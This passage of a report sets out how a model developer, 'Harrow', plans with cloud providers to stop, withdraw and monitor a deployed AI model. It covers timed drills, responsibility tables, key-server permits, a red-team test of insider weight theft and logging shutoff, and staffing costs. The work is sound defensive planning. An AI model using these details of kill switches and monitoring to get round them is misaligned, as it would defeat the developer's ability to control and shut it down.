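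Emergency contacts need to be kept current. AWS emails questions about suspected misuse to the address on the customer's account, and it may suspend a customer that doesn't reply. If that address belongs to an engineer who has left, the customer could lose access without having seen the question. The 15-minute deadline in Harrow's clause follows CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), under which platform providers should define service levels that limit the time they add to incident response.

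### Three drills

Harrow can test the table by practising the emergencies it is meant for. Staff should know that drills happen but not when, and some drills should begin at night or on a weekend.

| Drill | How Harrow runs it | Harrow passes if |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's control plane is down | For two hours, staff may not use the owner's management tools, status page or support website. They must stop a test copy of the model on the cluster. | Alerts keep arriving, staff reach the owner's duty officer within 10 minutes, and the test copy stops within 20 minutes |
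| An intruder controls a provider employee's account | The owner gives a hired tester the powers of one of its administrators. The tester tries to copy a dummy weights file, switch off logging and keep access after the account closes. | The tester gets no readable copy, Harrow has an alert within 15 minutes, the owner closes the account within 30, and nothing the tester set up still works an hour later |
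| Harrow must withdraw the model everywhere | Harrow and the platform withdraw an old version that only test accounts use. | Within 60 minutes of the decision, test requests fail on every service and in every region, no copy is still running, and users have a notice naming an alternative |

In the first drill, Harrow can stop the copy without the owner's tools by refusing to renew its permit to run. Permits last 15 minutes, so the 20-minute limit leaves five minutes to make the decision and check the result. The drill also shows whether Harrow's own alerts depend on the owner's systems.

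The second drill needs the owner's consent, and a provider with many tenants has good reason to refuse, because an outsider would hold administrator powers near other customers' machines. Harrow is more likely to get consent on a cluster that it leases alone. On the platform, it could ask for the results of a similar test that the platform's operator has run. Those results are weaker evidence because the operator chooses what to test and report.

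### Withdrawing the model within an hour

Harrow's third drill starts at 3 am on a Sunday. The times are invented, but several of the problems resemble what happened when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

| Minute | First attempt |
|---|---|
| 0 | Two people at Harrow approve the withdrawal |
| 2 | The duty engineer disables the keys |
| 6 | Harrow's direct service stops answering |
| 8 | The engineer emails Harrow's usual contact at the platform |
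| 31 | Nobody has replied, so the engineer calls the general support line, which asks for proof of identity |
| 52 | The platform withdraws the model in its main region |
| 60 | Test requests still succeed in two other regions, and an internal experiment on the cluster is still running |
| 88 | The last region stops answering |
| 140 | A software company that resells the model tells its own users why their requests are failing |

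Harrow fails the drill, and most of the delay comes from one cell in the table. The "operates" entry in the full-stop row is "platform at Harrow's request", which identifies a company but not the person, phone number or deadline the engineer needed.

The table also treats the platform as a single place, but cloud services often handle regions separately. On Bedrock, for instance, a customer has to change its data-retention setting separately in each region.

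Nobody had listed the internal experiment, because Harrow's staff thought of the model as something they sold. The experiment's copy of the model had already loaded its weights, so disabling the keys didn't affect it.

The table doesn't include resellers, although companies such as GitHub and Netlify had to tell their own users when Fable 5 became unavailable.

Harrow repairs the table by splitting the full stop into four rows.

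| Function | Answers for it | Decides | Operates | Sees | Can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the direct service | Harrow | Duty officer and one colleague | Duty engineer | Harrow, through test requests from outside its network | Harrow, and owner in an emergency |
| Withdraw from the platform | Harrow | Duty officer and one colleague | Duty engineer, with a command that disables one version in every region; the platform's duty officer if it fails | Harrow, through a test account in each region | Harrow and platform |
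| End internal copies | Harrow | Duty officer and one colleague | Duty engineer | Harrow, from the key server's list of machines that loaded the weights | Harrow, and owner in an emergency |
| Tell resellers | The company that sells to them | Duty officer | Automatic notice to a list that each seller maintains | Each seller, from resellers' confirmations | Reseller, in its own product |

The key server's list is the most useful addition because every copy had to obtain a key before it could load. Harrow can compare that list with the machines it has shut down instead of relying on engineers' memories of what was running.

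On the second attempt, the engineer disables the keys at minute 2 and sends the platform command at minute 9. The last region stops responding at minute 24 and the internal experiment ends at minute 31, so Harrow passes. If the platform had refused to provide the command, its duty officer would have had 15 minutes to act after a verified call, and Harrow could still have finished within the hour.

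The drill relies on test requests because notices are poor evidence that a model has stopped. On the night of the Fable 5 withdrawal, Willison, who tested only one account, sent the model a short message about once a minute. It kept replying until 9:59 pm Eastern time, 69 minutes after Anthropic's status page announced the suspension.

Notices can also declare an incident over too early. Netlify marked its Fable incident as resolved on 15 June, according to Pingoru, but the model didn't return until July. The error message Willison received was more useful because it told users to switch to Opus 4.8.

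Running the drill on an old version with no real customers is safe, but it also makes the decision easy. Harrow's managers should practise making the decision separately, with incomplete evidence and an estimate of the revenue the company would lose.

### What in-house control costs

Most of the cost is staff. A year has 8,760 hours, and an employee works about 1,750 of them after holidays, illness and training. Keeping one person on duty at all times therefore takes five employees, or ten if two are on duty so that they can approve each other's actions.

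The next table estimates Harrow's costs at $400,000 per employee, including taxes and equipment. Developers publish little about such costs, so the estimate is rough.

| Item | Employees | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two responders on duty at all hours | 10 | $4.0 million |
| Key server, sign-in system and stop commands | 4 | $1.6 million |
| Classifiers, monitoring and investigations | 5 | $2.0 million |
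| Contracts, checks on providers and drills | 2 | $0.8 million |
| Second site for keys, alerts and logs | None extra | $0.6 million |
| Total | 21 | $9.0 million |

Harrow would need 7% of its employees for this work. A developer with 30 employees would need 70%.

Even a large developer has to take people away from other work. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it explained that in the month before the model first launched, it had moved staff from various teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards.

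Storing text for monitoring is cheap. If Harrow handles 100 million requests a month at 10 kilobytes each, storing the resulting terabyte costs about $25 a month at typical cloud prices. Scanning that text with a small model at five cents per million tokens would cost $12,500 a month. If the scan flags one request in 100,000 and a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each, the reviews take 250 hours a month, or nearly two employees' time.

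Some of these costs can move to customers. Anthropic charges nothing for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but customers who keep the records in their own cloud account pay for storing, reading, writing and transferring them, according to Help Net Security.

Delay can cost more than salaries. Two-person approval adds little delay, since 60 requests a week with a 15-minute wait add up to only 15 hours. Moving to a new provider takes much longer because engineers first have to adapt the key checks and the monitoring. If Harrow leases a second cluster for $10 million a month and leaves it idle for the six weeks this takes, it wastes $15 million, more than the year's budget above. It can avoid much of that waste by using the new machines for work that doesn't involve the weights, such as preparing training data, until the safeguards are ready.

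CoSAI's implementation plan also suggests that the work takes months. It has a 30-day phase for assessment and planning, a 90-day phase for putting the framework in place and a 12-month phase for reaching what CoSAI calls operational maturity.

### Where a small developer should accept the provider's service

A developer with 30 employees shouldn't try to copy Harrow. It should let a large provider secure the buildings, firmware and hypervisor, and use the provider's key service with its own strict policy. It can also sell only through a managed platform. The platform's staff check customers' identities and watch for stolen logins all night, and they would do this better than a single on-call engineer at the developer.

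The developer gives up real protection by doing this, since the provider could then read the developer's weights. Whether the developer can accept that risk depends on the model. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, a theft would hurt the developer's business but give an attacker little new power.

Even then, it should decide for itself when a model is safe to release, and export its logs to a second company. It also needs a tested way to withdraw a version and a phone number that somebody answers. Two engineers could look after these alongside other work. It can make up for some of its weak bargaining power by joining with other small tenants and hiring one firm to inspect the provider they share.

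This stops being enough when the developer trains a model that can do serious harm and that no freely available model can match. The developer then has to pay for more of Harrow's safeguards or limit the model to a few customers it can watch closely. If it can't do either, it should delay the release, because with a provider's standard service it can't tell whether someone at the provider has copied the weights.
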